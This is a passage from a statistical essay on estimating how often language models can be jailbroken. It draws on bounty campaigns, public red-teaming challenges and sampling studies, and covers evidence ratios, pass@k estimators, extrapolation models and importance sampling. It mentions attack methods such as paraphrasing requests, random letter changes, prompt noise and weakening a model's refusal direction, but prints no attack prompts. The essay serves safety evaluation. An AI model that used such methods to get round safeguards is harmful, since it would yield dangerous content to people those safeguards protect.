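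The standard deviation of these four sizes is about 59% of their mean, which corresponds to a $k$ close to 3. This is only a rough guide to how much a campaign's size can vary, because the campaigns were not repeats of one plan. If Anthropic had published only the average of 422,000, the upper limit after a clean campaign would have been about 5 in 422,000 instead of 3 in 422,000. The correction is unnecessary because Cunningham and colleagues published each count.

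*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic campaign to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of harmful questions. Over two months, 183 active participants found none. Hours of work are harder to count than queries. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total from usage logs, which they calibrated against the participants' own reports, at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

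That interval hardly changes the conclusion, even though its upper end is more than twice its lower end. It corresponds to a gamma distribution with $k$ of about 16, which raises the 3.0 in the rule of three to 3.3 and moves the limit from one universal jailbreak per 1,575 hours to one per 1,430. A systematic error would matter more. Sharma and colleagues warn that self-reports may overstate the hours, and if the true total was 3,242, the limit is one per 1,080 hours.

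### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by comparing two hypotheses about the model. Under one, the rate has an unacceptable value $p_u$, and under the other it has a lower, acceptable value $p_s$. The evidence ratio is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For $n$ independent attempts without a success, it is

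$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds on the higher rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the lower rate.

Kaur's main example compares jailbreak rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 using 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The probability of finding no jailbreaks is 59% under the higher rate and 77% under the lower one, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% chance. One jailbreak in the 520 attempts would have been stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.54, and would have put that chance at 61%.

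For more common failures the order reverses. When comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result gives a ratio of about 0.07. A single jailbreak now also favours the lower rate, with a ratio of about 0.15, because five would be expected at the higher rate. Kaur uses this to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Benchmarks work for common failures, and the number of prompts they need is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, getting the ratio down to 0.1 takes 4,602 clean attempts for an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 for 1 in 10,000.

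The formula assumes that $n$ is known. If only the average size is known, each probability has to be averaged over the possible sizes, which can destroy most of the evidence. Take two rates under which an average campaign would find 10 jailbreaks or 5. At a fixed size, a clean result has a ratio of

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-5}}\approx 0.007,$$

which would reduce even odds on the higher rate to less than a 1% chance. With $k=1$ the ratio is

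$$\frac{1/(1+10)}{1/(1+5)}=\frac{6}{11}\approx 0.55,$$

which leaves a 35% chance. The intermediate values are 0.06 for $k=10$ and 0.23 for $k=3$.

The evidence is so weak at $k=1$ because most clean campaigns were small and would probably have been clean under either rate. A larger average size doesn't solve this problem, because the ratio can never fall below 0.5 when $k=1$ and one rate is twice the other. The solution is to learn how many attempts the campaign actually made. If it made the average number, the ratio returns to 0.007, and if it made only a tenth of that number, the ratio is 0.61.

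Skill can also vary between campaigns, and counting attempts doesn't correct for this. If all campaigns are the same size but their success rates follow a gamma distribution because some teams are better than others, the share of clean campaigns is again $(1+pn/k)^{-k}$, where $p$ is now the average rate. Kaur describes a related problem within benchmarks, where prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. This clustering makes a clean result more likely than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

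Kaur argues that when attackers learn as they go, the whole campaign is one independent trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. The relevant probabilities are the chance that the whole procedure breaks an unsafe model and the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. In an invented example where these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.11, the same as about 4,400 failed fixed prompts at Kaur's rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. If they are 90% and 85%, the ratio is 0.67. Testers can estimate the first probability by running the same procedure on a model they know to be vulnerable, but Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report it.

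### Three challenges with a closing date

Sharma and colleagues describe a two-month campaign run through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who report security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to \$15,000 for a method that extracted answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports, of which nine had answers to more than six questions and none had answers to all ten.

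So the campaign produced no universal jailbreaks, but it did produce single harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues later ran a random sample of the participants' prompts against several versions of the model. With one classifier screening the prompts and another screening the answers, about 0.5% of the prompts still got an answer with enough detail. On a model with no safeguards, the figure was only about 16%, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

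Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public and reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with later updates. From 3 to 10 February 2025, 339 people tried to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Four participants (one a two-person team) passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another was a borderline case. The demonstration ended on the announced date rather than at the first success.

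The number of successes depends heavily on the criterion. All 339 participants passed the first level, which suggests that Anthropic counted as participants only people who had passed it. Four passed the last level, one of them with a universal method. This gives 1.3 full passes or 0.33 universal jailbreaks per 100,000 chats.

The reported totals also leave some doubt about when the counting stopped. The Decoder quotes a 9 February announcement by Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, that someone had passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. Anthropic later gave nearly the same totals for the whole demonstration, so at least one set must be too rough to show how much work people did between the first full pass and the end. A reader who estimated a rate from Leike's figures would be using a different stopping rule, because that count ended at a success rather than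 after a set period.

A much larger challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The targets were AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a database to carry out tasks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants competed for \$171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

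That comes to about 3.4% of attempts, but the paper's headline success rate is 12.7%, which is successes divided by user sessions. If both figures cover the same data, a session contained between three and four attempts on average. Neither rate is wrong, but comparing the 12.7% with a per-attempt rate from another campaign would overstate the difference almost fourfold.

With 62,000 successes, random variation in the size of the campaign hardly affects the estimated rate. If there had been 30% more or fewer attempts, the number of successes would have changed roughly in proportion. The clean-campaign problem arises with rare events such as universal jailbreaks.

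### When the rate changes during the campaign

The timing of the successes in Anthropic's demonstration is hard to reconcile with a constant rate. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. If each pass had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance that all four would fall on the last two is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^4\approx 0.7\%.$$

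This calculation tests a pattern already noticed in the data, so the 0.7% exaggerates how surprising it is. But there are good reasons to expect more successes towards the end. Participants had to work through the earlier levels first, and an automated grader gave them quick feedback on whether an answer was good enough. On 5 February, Anthropic also added prizes of \$10,000 for the first full pass and \$20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak, which probably attracted more effort and better attackers.

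If the demonstration had ended after five days, it would have recorded no full passes. Suppose it had logged 200,000 chats by then (Anthropic doesn't give daily totals). Even with every chat counted correctly, the rule of three would have put the upper limit at 1.5 full passes per 100,000 chats. The next two days would have put that limit in doubt, with four passes in the remaining 100,000 chats, a rate of 4 per 100,000. A campaign with a fixed sample of 200,000 chats would have made the same error, so the error doesn't come from the number of attempts being random.

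Late entry can have a similar effect on comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 joined the agent challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. Participants had already practised on other models for weeks. Attacks that broke one model often worked on others, so some participants probably had methods ready to use. The models present from the start also faced the clumsy early attempts, which lowered their average attack success rates.

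### Attempts or hours in the denominator

A campaign that runs for a set period has two natural measures of size, attempts and hours. If attackers make $v$ attempts per hour, then

$$\text{jailbreaks per hour} = p\times v.$$

Both measures give the same ranking of two models' robustness as long as $v$ is the same in both campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues chose the rate per query because their campaigns differed in size and they expected their other measures to depend much more strongly on the amount of red-teaming. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

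| Version of the classifiers | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The production version looks almost four times as robust as the last generation, but the vulnerability counts are small. If both had the same true rate, the production version's share of the queries would still yield at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The difference is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, even before accounting for changes in the attackers and their methods. A rate based on one success also depends on a single scoring decision, which can be disputed. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after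 its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues also had to choose which queries to count in the denominator. They counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people using the free access for other purposes. This is sensible, but it makes the size of the campaign depend slightly on the results. If an attacker was so skilled that the classifiers rarely refused their queries, those queries would be left out of the count, and the estimated rate would be a little too high.

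The production campaign found one jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, a total that includes the hours of everyone who found nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also report a "discovery time" of 30 hours for the same jailbreak, which is how long the successful attacker reported spending on it. Using 30 hours as the average effort per jailbreak would overestimate the rate by a factor of nearly 60.

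Measuring success per hour instead of per attempt can also change the size of the difference between two campaigns. Participants made about 81 attempts per hour in the public demonstration and about 114 in the production campaign. The production campaign's rate of discovery was 38% of the demonstration's rate of full passes when measured per attempt, and 53% when measured per hour. The campaigns used different criteria for success, so neither percentage is a fair comparison of the two systems, but the percentages differ from each other only because participants in the production campaign made attempts faster.

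The UK AI Security Institute reports its results as the expert time needed to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the Institute (Davies, 2025), compares kinds of request and gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

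These tests ended when the experts succeeded, not at a deadline. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so by Kaur's argument its experts' success is almost no evidence of how safe a system is. The time they need can still distinguish systems, but a single waiting time is a noisy measurement. If jailbreaks turned up at the same constant hourly rate in both systems, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. The Institute has a further reason to believe that the second system was harder to break, because it required a new method, while a publicly known one worked on the first.

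| Campaign | What ended it | People | Hours | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty, two months | End of the period | 183 active | about 4,720 | – | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, 3–10 February 2025 | Announced date | 339 | about 3,700 | over 300,000 chats | 4 full passes, 1 of them universal |
| Agent challenge, 8 March–6 April 2025 | Announced date | almost 2,000 | – | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 rule violations |
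| Bounty on the production classifiers | Not stated | – | about 1,736 | about 198,000 | 1 high-risk vulnerability |
| UK AI Security Institute, two systems | First universal jailbreak | Expert testers | 10 minutes; over 7 hours | – | 1 for each system |

### Who attacks, and how hard they try

Neither the rate per attempt nor the rate per hour corrects for skill. Suppose ten experts each work for 100 hours, make 20 careful attempts per hour and find two jailbreaks between them. That is one per 10,000 attempts, or one per 500 hours. If 90 beginners also work for 100 hours each, make 50 attempts per hour and find nothing, the campaign still has two jailbreaks, but now over 470,000 attempts and 10,000 hours. The rate per attempt falls by a factor of 23.5 and the rate per hour by a factor of 10, although the model and the experts' results haven't changed.

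A similar effect probably applies to all the public challenges. No participant in the bounty on the two-stage classifiers found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one per 190,000 queries for those participants. The limit doesn't apply to experts outside the bounty, who are a different source of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues mention that such experts did find some universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

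Anthropic also changed the conditions for the two later versions. It raised the maximum reward to \$35,000, paid more for attacks that worked on many questions and less for narrower ones, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Better-informed attackers should find more per query, so if these changes had any effect, they probably made the later versions look worse than they were. The production version would then have improved by more than the fall from 1.9 to 0.5 suggests, although a single vulnerability is too little evidence to be confident.

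Prizes continue to grow. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the new contest for attacks on AI agents, announced in October 2026, offers \$300,000. The extra money will tend to lower the success rate per attempt if it mainly attracts beginners, and raise it if it attracts specialists. Comparing the new contest with the one in 2025 would therefore require results from people who entered both, or at least separate figures for experienced participants.

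Testers can avoid some of these problems by attacking every model in the same way and measuring the cost in money. FAR.AI, a research organisation, did this with four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under \$300 each, but did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attackers and conditions were the same, the ranking is much easier to trust than a comparison between separate contests. The strength of the two clean results depends on how much the testers spent and how many independent attempts that bought.

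When the limit applies to each person, the choice between a time limit and an attempt limit can also affect the estimated rate if skill is related to speed. Suppose half the participants are careful attackers, who make 20 attempts per hour and succeed 10 times per 100,000 attempts, and half are hasty ones, who make 50 attempts per hour and succeed once per 100,000. If everyone makes 1,000 attempts, the pooled rate averages 5.5 per 100,000. If everyone works for 20 hours, the hasty attackers make five sevenths of the attempts, and the pooled rate averages about 3.6 per 100,000.

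Here a time limit lowers the rate by about a third, but it would raise the rate if the better attackers were also faster. Counting the attempts doesn't remove the difference, because each figure is an unbiased estimate for its own mix of attackers. A limit on the campaign as a whole has no such effect if everyone works at a steady speed until the end, since the hasty attackers then make five sevenths of the attempts under either rule. If the organisers publish each participant's attempts and successes, readers can calculate the rate for any mix of those participants.

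## Ten thousand samples for each of 313 harmful requests

The mix of requests affects a jailbreak rate as much as the mix of attackers does. Testers can hold the mix of requests constant by making the same number of attempts on each one. Angell and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. They sampled 10,000 replies to each request from each of five openly available models, or 3.13 million replies per model. An attempt here is one request with one reply.

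The requests were plain questions with no attack wording, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. A harmful reply still counts as a jailbreak. A judge model gave each reply one of five scores from 0 to 1, and replies that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful. One reply that scored 0.75 warned that fake passports are illegal and then listed the general steps for making one.

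Angell and colleagues also took one "greedy" reply to each request, which the model produces by always choosing its most probable next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

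The two columns differ in sampling method as well as in the number of tries. A greedy reply is the same every time, so a request that gets a harmful reply in 30% of random samples can still get a greedy refusal. But the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose steadily as the number of random samples grew, so most of the increase probably comes from repetition.

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. Testers would therefore have called Llama safer if they had stopped at 100 samples per request, and Qwen safer if they had stopped at 10,000.

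A request counts as broken if the judge flags at least one reply, so the result is very sensitive to the judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then after 10,000 samples each, 63% of requests that drew only harmless replies would be counted as broken. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than this. Even if every flag on Olmo's replies was wrong, the false-alarm rate would be about 2 in 100,000, which could not produce Llama's 74.0%.

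But the judge may err more often on some models' replies than on others', and judges differ a lot. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, had two judge models score the same replies from a small Qwen model. One flagged 4.4% of them and the other 0.3%. In a blind check, humans found only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second.

### Requests that only look safe

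Let $p_i$ be the jailbreak rate of request $i$. If $c_i$ of its $n$ replies are harmful, $c_i/n$ is an unbiased estimate of $p_i$, because the testers chose $n$ in advance. The estimate's precision depends on the number of harmful replies. A request with a jailbreak rate of 1 in 1,000 produces an average of ten harmful replies in 10,000 attempts. If it produces exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 to 18 in 10,000.

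For rates below about $1/n$, the estimate is usually zero. A request with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance of producing no harmful replies in 10,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a request that produced none could have a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. The 82% of requests that never broke Olmo may therefore include some that would break it at the 20,000th attempt and some that never would, and 10,000 samples aren't enough to tell them apart.

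The estimate also applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and found that a paraphrase could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the worst paraphrase. They then sampled 100 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 original requests and got at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests. When they used the worst paraphrase of each request, this rose to 61%. So ten thousand attempts on a single wording can miss a weakness that a few hundred attempts spread over many wordings would find.

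How to divide a fixed number of attempts depends on the purpose. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with 10,000 attempts in total. Their estimates of how many requests have rates near zero were best with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Making 10,000 attempts on each of a few hundred requests is a very inefficient way to learn about requests in general, but it is the only direct way to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 for a particular request.

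### The rate per attempt and the share of requests broken

With equal numbers of attempts, the pooled rate is an unbiased estimate of the average of the $p_i$. The share of requests broken within $N$ attempts is a different quantity. For $R$ requests its expected value is

$$S(N)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right],$$

which can only rise as $N$ grows.

Suppose one model gives harmful replies half the time to 5% of requests and never to the rest, while another gives them to every request an average of once in 1,000 attempts. The average rates are 2.5% and 0.1%, so the first model looks 25 times worse. But with 1,000 attempts per request, attackers break 5% of requests on the first model and about 63% on the second. The average rate predicts how many harmful replies a model will produce if users send these requests equally often, while $S(N)$ predicts how many of the requests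 a persistent attacker can get answered.

Feng and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One attack uses a trained model to add misleading text to the request, and the other randomly changes letters and capitalization. The fitted distributions imply average success rates per attempt of about 27% for the trained model and 15% for the random changes. But the random changes overtook the trained model at about 15 attempts per request, and within 1,000 attempts they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

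When jailbreaks are rare, the share of requests broken is also the noisier measure. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests against a protected version of Gemma-2-9B, then repeated the test with a new random seed. The pooled rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%, while the share of requests broken fell from 15% to 8%. The first run had only 22 successes, and with so few, the number of different requests they fall on depends largely on chance.

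### Estimating success within *k* attempts

A tester who has made $n$ attempts on a request, $c$ of them successful, may want to estimate the chance of at least one success in a smaller number of attempts, $k$. Substituting the observed rate $c/n$ for the true success rate $p$ gives $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which is too low on average because the curve $(1-p)^k$ bends upwards, like the curve for mutant-free cultures.

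The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure code-writing models, avoids this bias. It is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts, drawn from the $n$, that contain no success. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that the estimator is unbiased. Each group contains a success with the same probability as $k$ new attempts would, so the expected share of groups with a success equals that probability.

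With five attempts, one success and $k=2$, there are ten possible pairs, and four of them include the success. The estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{4}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}}=1-\frac{6}{10}=40\%.$$

The shortcut gives 36%, which happens to be right if the true rate is 20%. But over all the records that five attempts could produce at that rate, the shortcut averages 32.8%, while the standard estimator averages the correct 36%.

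The estimator needs $n$ to be at least $k$, and Walder and Karkhanis show that no unbiased estimator exists otherwise. With one attempt and $k=2$, for example, an estimator can take only two values, $a$ after a failure and $b$ after a success, so its average is $a+(b-a)p$. This is linear in $p$, but the chance of success within two attempts is $2p-p^2$, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ makes them equal for every $p$. In general, the average of an estimator based on $n$ attempts is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, so it can't match the target, which has degree $k$, when $n<k$.

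The estimator lets readers compare campaigns of different lengths. If one campaign made 10,000 attempts per request and another made 100, readers who have the counts for each request can calculate both shares at $k=100$. Comparing the published shares directly would favour the model in the shorter campaign.

At $k=n$, the estimate for a single request is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) derive the estimate's variance as $(1-p)^n-(1-p)^{2n}$, which never exceeds a quarter. The share of the 313 requests broken therefore has a standard deviation of at most 2.8 percentage points, so repeating the 10,000-sample test on the same requests would probably change the results in the table very little.

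All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 attempts in their first test were close to one attempt repeated 100 times, because the prompt never changed and they had set the model's temperature to zero. They raised the temperature and reran the whole test. They recommend routinely counting the distinct replies to each request, although a safety filter that always returns the same refusal will also produce identical replies.

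### Three predictions beyond the sampled range

For $k$ larger than $n$, testers must make an assumption about how jailbreak rates vary across requests. For any one request, the chance that $N$ attempts all fail shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain that the average of this chance over many requests can shrink much more slowly, because the easy requests break early and only the hard ones remain. They prove that success follows a power law in $N$ only if the distribution of rates also follows a power law near zero. The prediction therefore depends mainly on rates too low for the sample to measure.

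Feng and colleagues assumed in January 2026 that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1},$$

and $\alpha$ determines how many requests have rates near zero. For large $N$, the share of unbroken requests is then proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.3$, every tenfold increase in attempts halves it.

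They tested this by using 100 attempts on each of 159 requests to predict the share of requests that would be broken within 1,000 attempts, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 cases.

Under a Beta distribution, every request breaks eventually. That may be wrong if some requests always trigger a refusal, so Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a fraction of requests has a rate of exactly zero, which makes the share broken level off below 100%.

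Zhang and colleagues tried this version in July 2026, and it failed to match the data they had used to fit it. For three models, it gave 55%, 19% and 9% of requests broken within 100 attempts, but the measured shares were 67%, 22% and 15%. They drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. They blame the Beta part, because some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others broke only rarely. Their fitting method may also have contributed, since it matched averages of the rates rather than directly fitting the share of requests broken.

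In September 2026, Biroli proposed a third distribution, the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the rate approximately follows a bell curve. It has fewer requests with extremely low rates than a Beta distribution does, so the share of unbroken requests falls faster than any fixed power of $N$.

The three assumptions can agree closely within the sampled range and still differ greatly beyond it. In the invented example below, the parameters make the three assumptions agree on the share of unbroken requests at both 10 and 100 attempts.

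| Attempts per request | Beta | Beta, with 20% of requests at zero | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 100 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 30% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 23% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 20% | 0.003% |

Biroli compared the log-normal and Beta predictions on two Qwen models with 400 requests. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Biroli fitted both distributions on up to 100 noisy versions of each prompt, then used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions. The log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta predictions by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

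This is the best evidence so far on the choice of distribution, because it reaches ten times further than the test by Feng and colleagues, but it covers only two small models and mostly one kind of attack. Feng and colleagues also report that their remaining errors tended to be underestimates of the share of requests broken, as one would expect if the log-normal distribution is closer to the truth. If so, Beta predictions make models look safer against persistent attackers than they are. Assuming that some requests are unbreakable makes models look safer still, and that assumption is hard to check because 10,000 attempts can't distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1 in a million.

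A finite set of requests limits all such predictions. Once attackers have succeeded on nearly every request, the curve depends on the hardest one and falls exponentially, whatever the distribution. Biroli saw this in the Qwen data and showed that the exponential phase began later when the set contained more requests. The exponential fall is a property of the test set and does not indicate a sudden weakness in the model.

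Many earlier forecasts fitted a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic scales. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicted success rates above 100%. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the successes and attempts for each request worked better.

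That fit doesn't need equal numbers of attempts, which helps when a budget runs out partway through a set of requests. Feng and colleagues simulated campaigns in which the number of attempts per request varied randomly between a single attempt and twice the average. The predictions were less accurate than when the same total was divided equally, but still much better than the shortcut.

Kazdan and colleagues deliberately gave the requests unequal numbers of attempts. Each new attempt went to the request with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. The number of attempts on a request therefore depends on its results, so $c_i/n_i$ may be biased. A campaign that leaves a request after its first success has a similar problem. The Beta fit remains valid because the choice of the next request depends only on results already in the record. That choice contributes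 a factor to the probability of the whole record, but the factor doesn't involve the unknown rates, so it doesn't affect which parameters fit best.

### Importance sampling

Testers can also reach lower rates without making more attempts. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, in which they draw replies from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful output more often and then correct for the alteration. If $P(x)$ is the probability of reply $x$ under the original model, $Q(x)$ is its probability under the altered copy, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

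$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,h(x_j).$$

Suppose the original gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the copy 1 time in 10, and every harmful reply is 1,000 times less likely under the original. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of a success, so the estimate is $0.05/500$, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original, the testers would find no harmful replies 95% of the time.

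To build the copy, Angell and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes refusals less common. To keep the copy similar to the original model, they also blended the two or switched back to the original after the first few words. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

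The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. These figures don't include the work of building and tuning the copy.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Any errors the judge makes also carry over into the estimates. The ordinary samples used as the reference are unreliable near 1 in 10,000, so the method's agreement with them is little evidence of its accuracy at much lower rates. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion, which is too low for any direct test to confirm.

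Importance sampling is unbiased as long as the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can. But if the copy rarely produces some kind of reply that is common among the original's harmful ones, most runs will miss it and estimate too low a rate. Occasionally a run will include one such reply with a huge weight and estimate far too high a rate. The average across runs is correct only because of these rare high estimates, much as rare jackpots account for most of the average number of mutants in a bacterial culture.

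Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a similar failure for even rarer events, in a related method that searches over inputs instead of replies. They studied cases where a random input makes a particular word fragment a very small model's top choice, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The search often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero.

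Their alternative is multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into a chain of more common steps. A 1-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance once the previous step has happened. At each step, the method keeps the cases that came closest to the event, copies them and varies the copies. It produced an estimate of zero less often, but it relies on a fitted description of the model's internal activity, and any error in that description can bias the result.

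## Attack loops that stop at the first jailbreak

Few testers sample 10,000 replies to every request. Most automated attacks instead repeat a loop: they make an attempt, score the reply and stop as soon as one counts as a jailbreak. If none does, they give up on the request after a maximum number of attempts, called the cap. They stop at the first jailbreak because an attacker needs only one success per request and every further query costs money.

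Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, stopped searching on a request when a judge model's score passed a threshold or after 10 queries. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, tried up to 10 strategies per request and moved on after the first success. Both papers report the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. Stopping at the first success doesn't change that share, because one success is enough for a request to count.

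Stopping at the first jailbreak does change any rate per attempt, because the results then determine the number of attempts. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its own attack, and 9.5 and 11.7 for two earlier ones. (These figures include some calls to helper models.) Inverting the 7.9 gives a success rate of about 13% per attempt, but a rate calculated this way can be far above or far below the average jailbreak rate of the requests, depending on how the testers combine them.

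### One request and one success

Let $T$ be the number of attempts up to and including the first success on a request with jailbreak rate $p$. The probability that $T=t$ is $(1-p)^{t-1}p$, because $t-1$ failures must come before the success. The obvious estimate of $p$ is $1/T$, and its average is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{t}\,p(1-p)^{t-1}=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^t}{t}=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

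The last step uses the series $-\ln(1-x)=x+x^2/2+x^3/3+\cdots$ with $x=1-p$. For $p=20\%$ the formula gives 40%, the average Ben reported when he attacked until his first success. The relative error grows as jailbreaks get rarer. The average estimate is 4.7 times the true rate when that rate is 1 in 100, and 9.2 times the true rate when it is 1 in 10,000.

A typical loop's estimate is much closer to the true rate than the average is. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, half of all loops need more than about 6,900 attempts, so the median estimate is about 1.4 in 10,000. The average is so high because about 1% of loops succeed within the first 100 attempts and give an estimate of at least 1%, a hundred times the true value. The chance that the estimate exceeds some value $x$ well above $p$ is about $p/x$. The sizes of mutant families in bacterial cultures have the same kind of tail because bacteria multiply,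 whereas the tail here comes only from dividing by a number of attempts that is occasionally very small.

A cap reduces the bias without removing it. If a loop that reaches a cap of $M$ attempts reports zero, the average estimate for a rare jailbreak is about

$$p\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1M\right),$$

which is 2.9 times the true rate for a cap of 10 and 5.2 times for a cap of 100.

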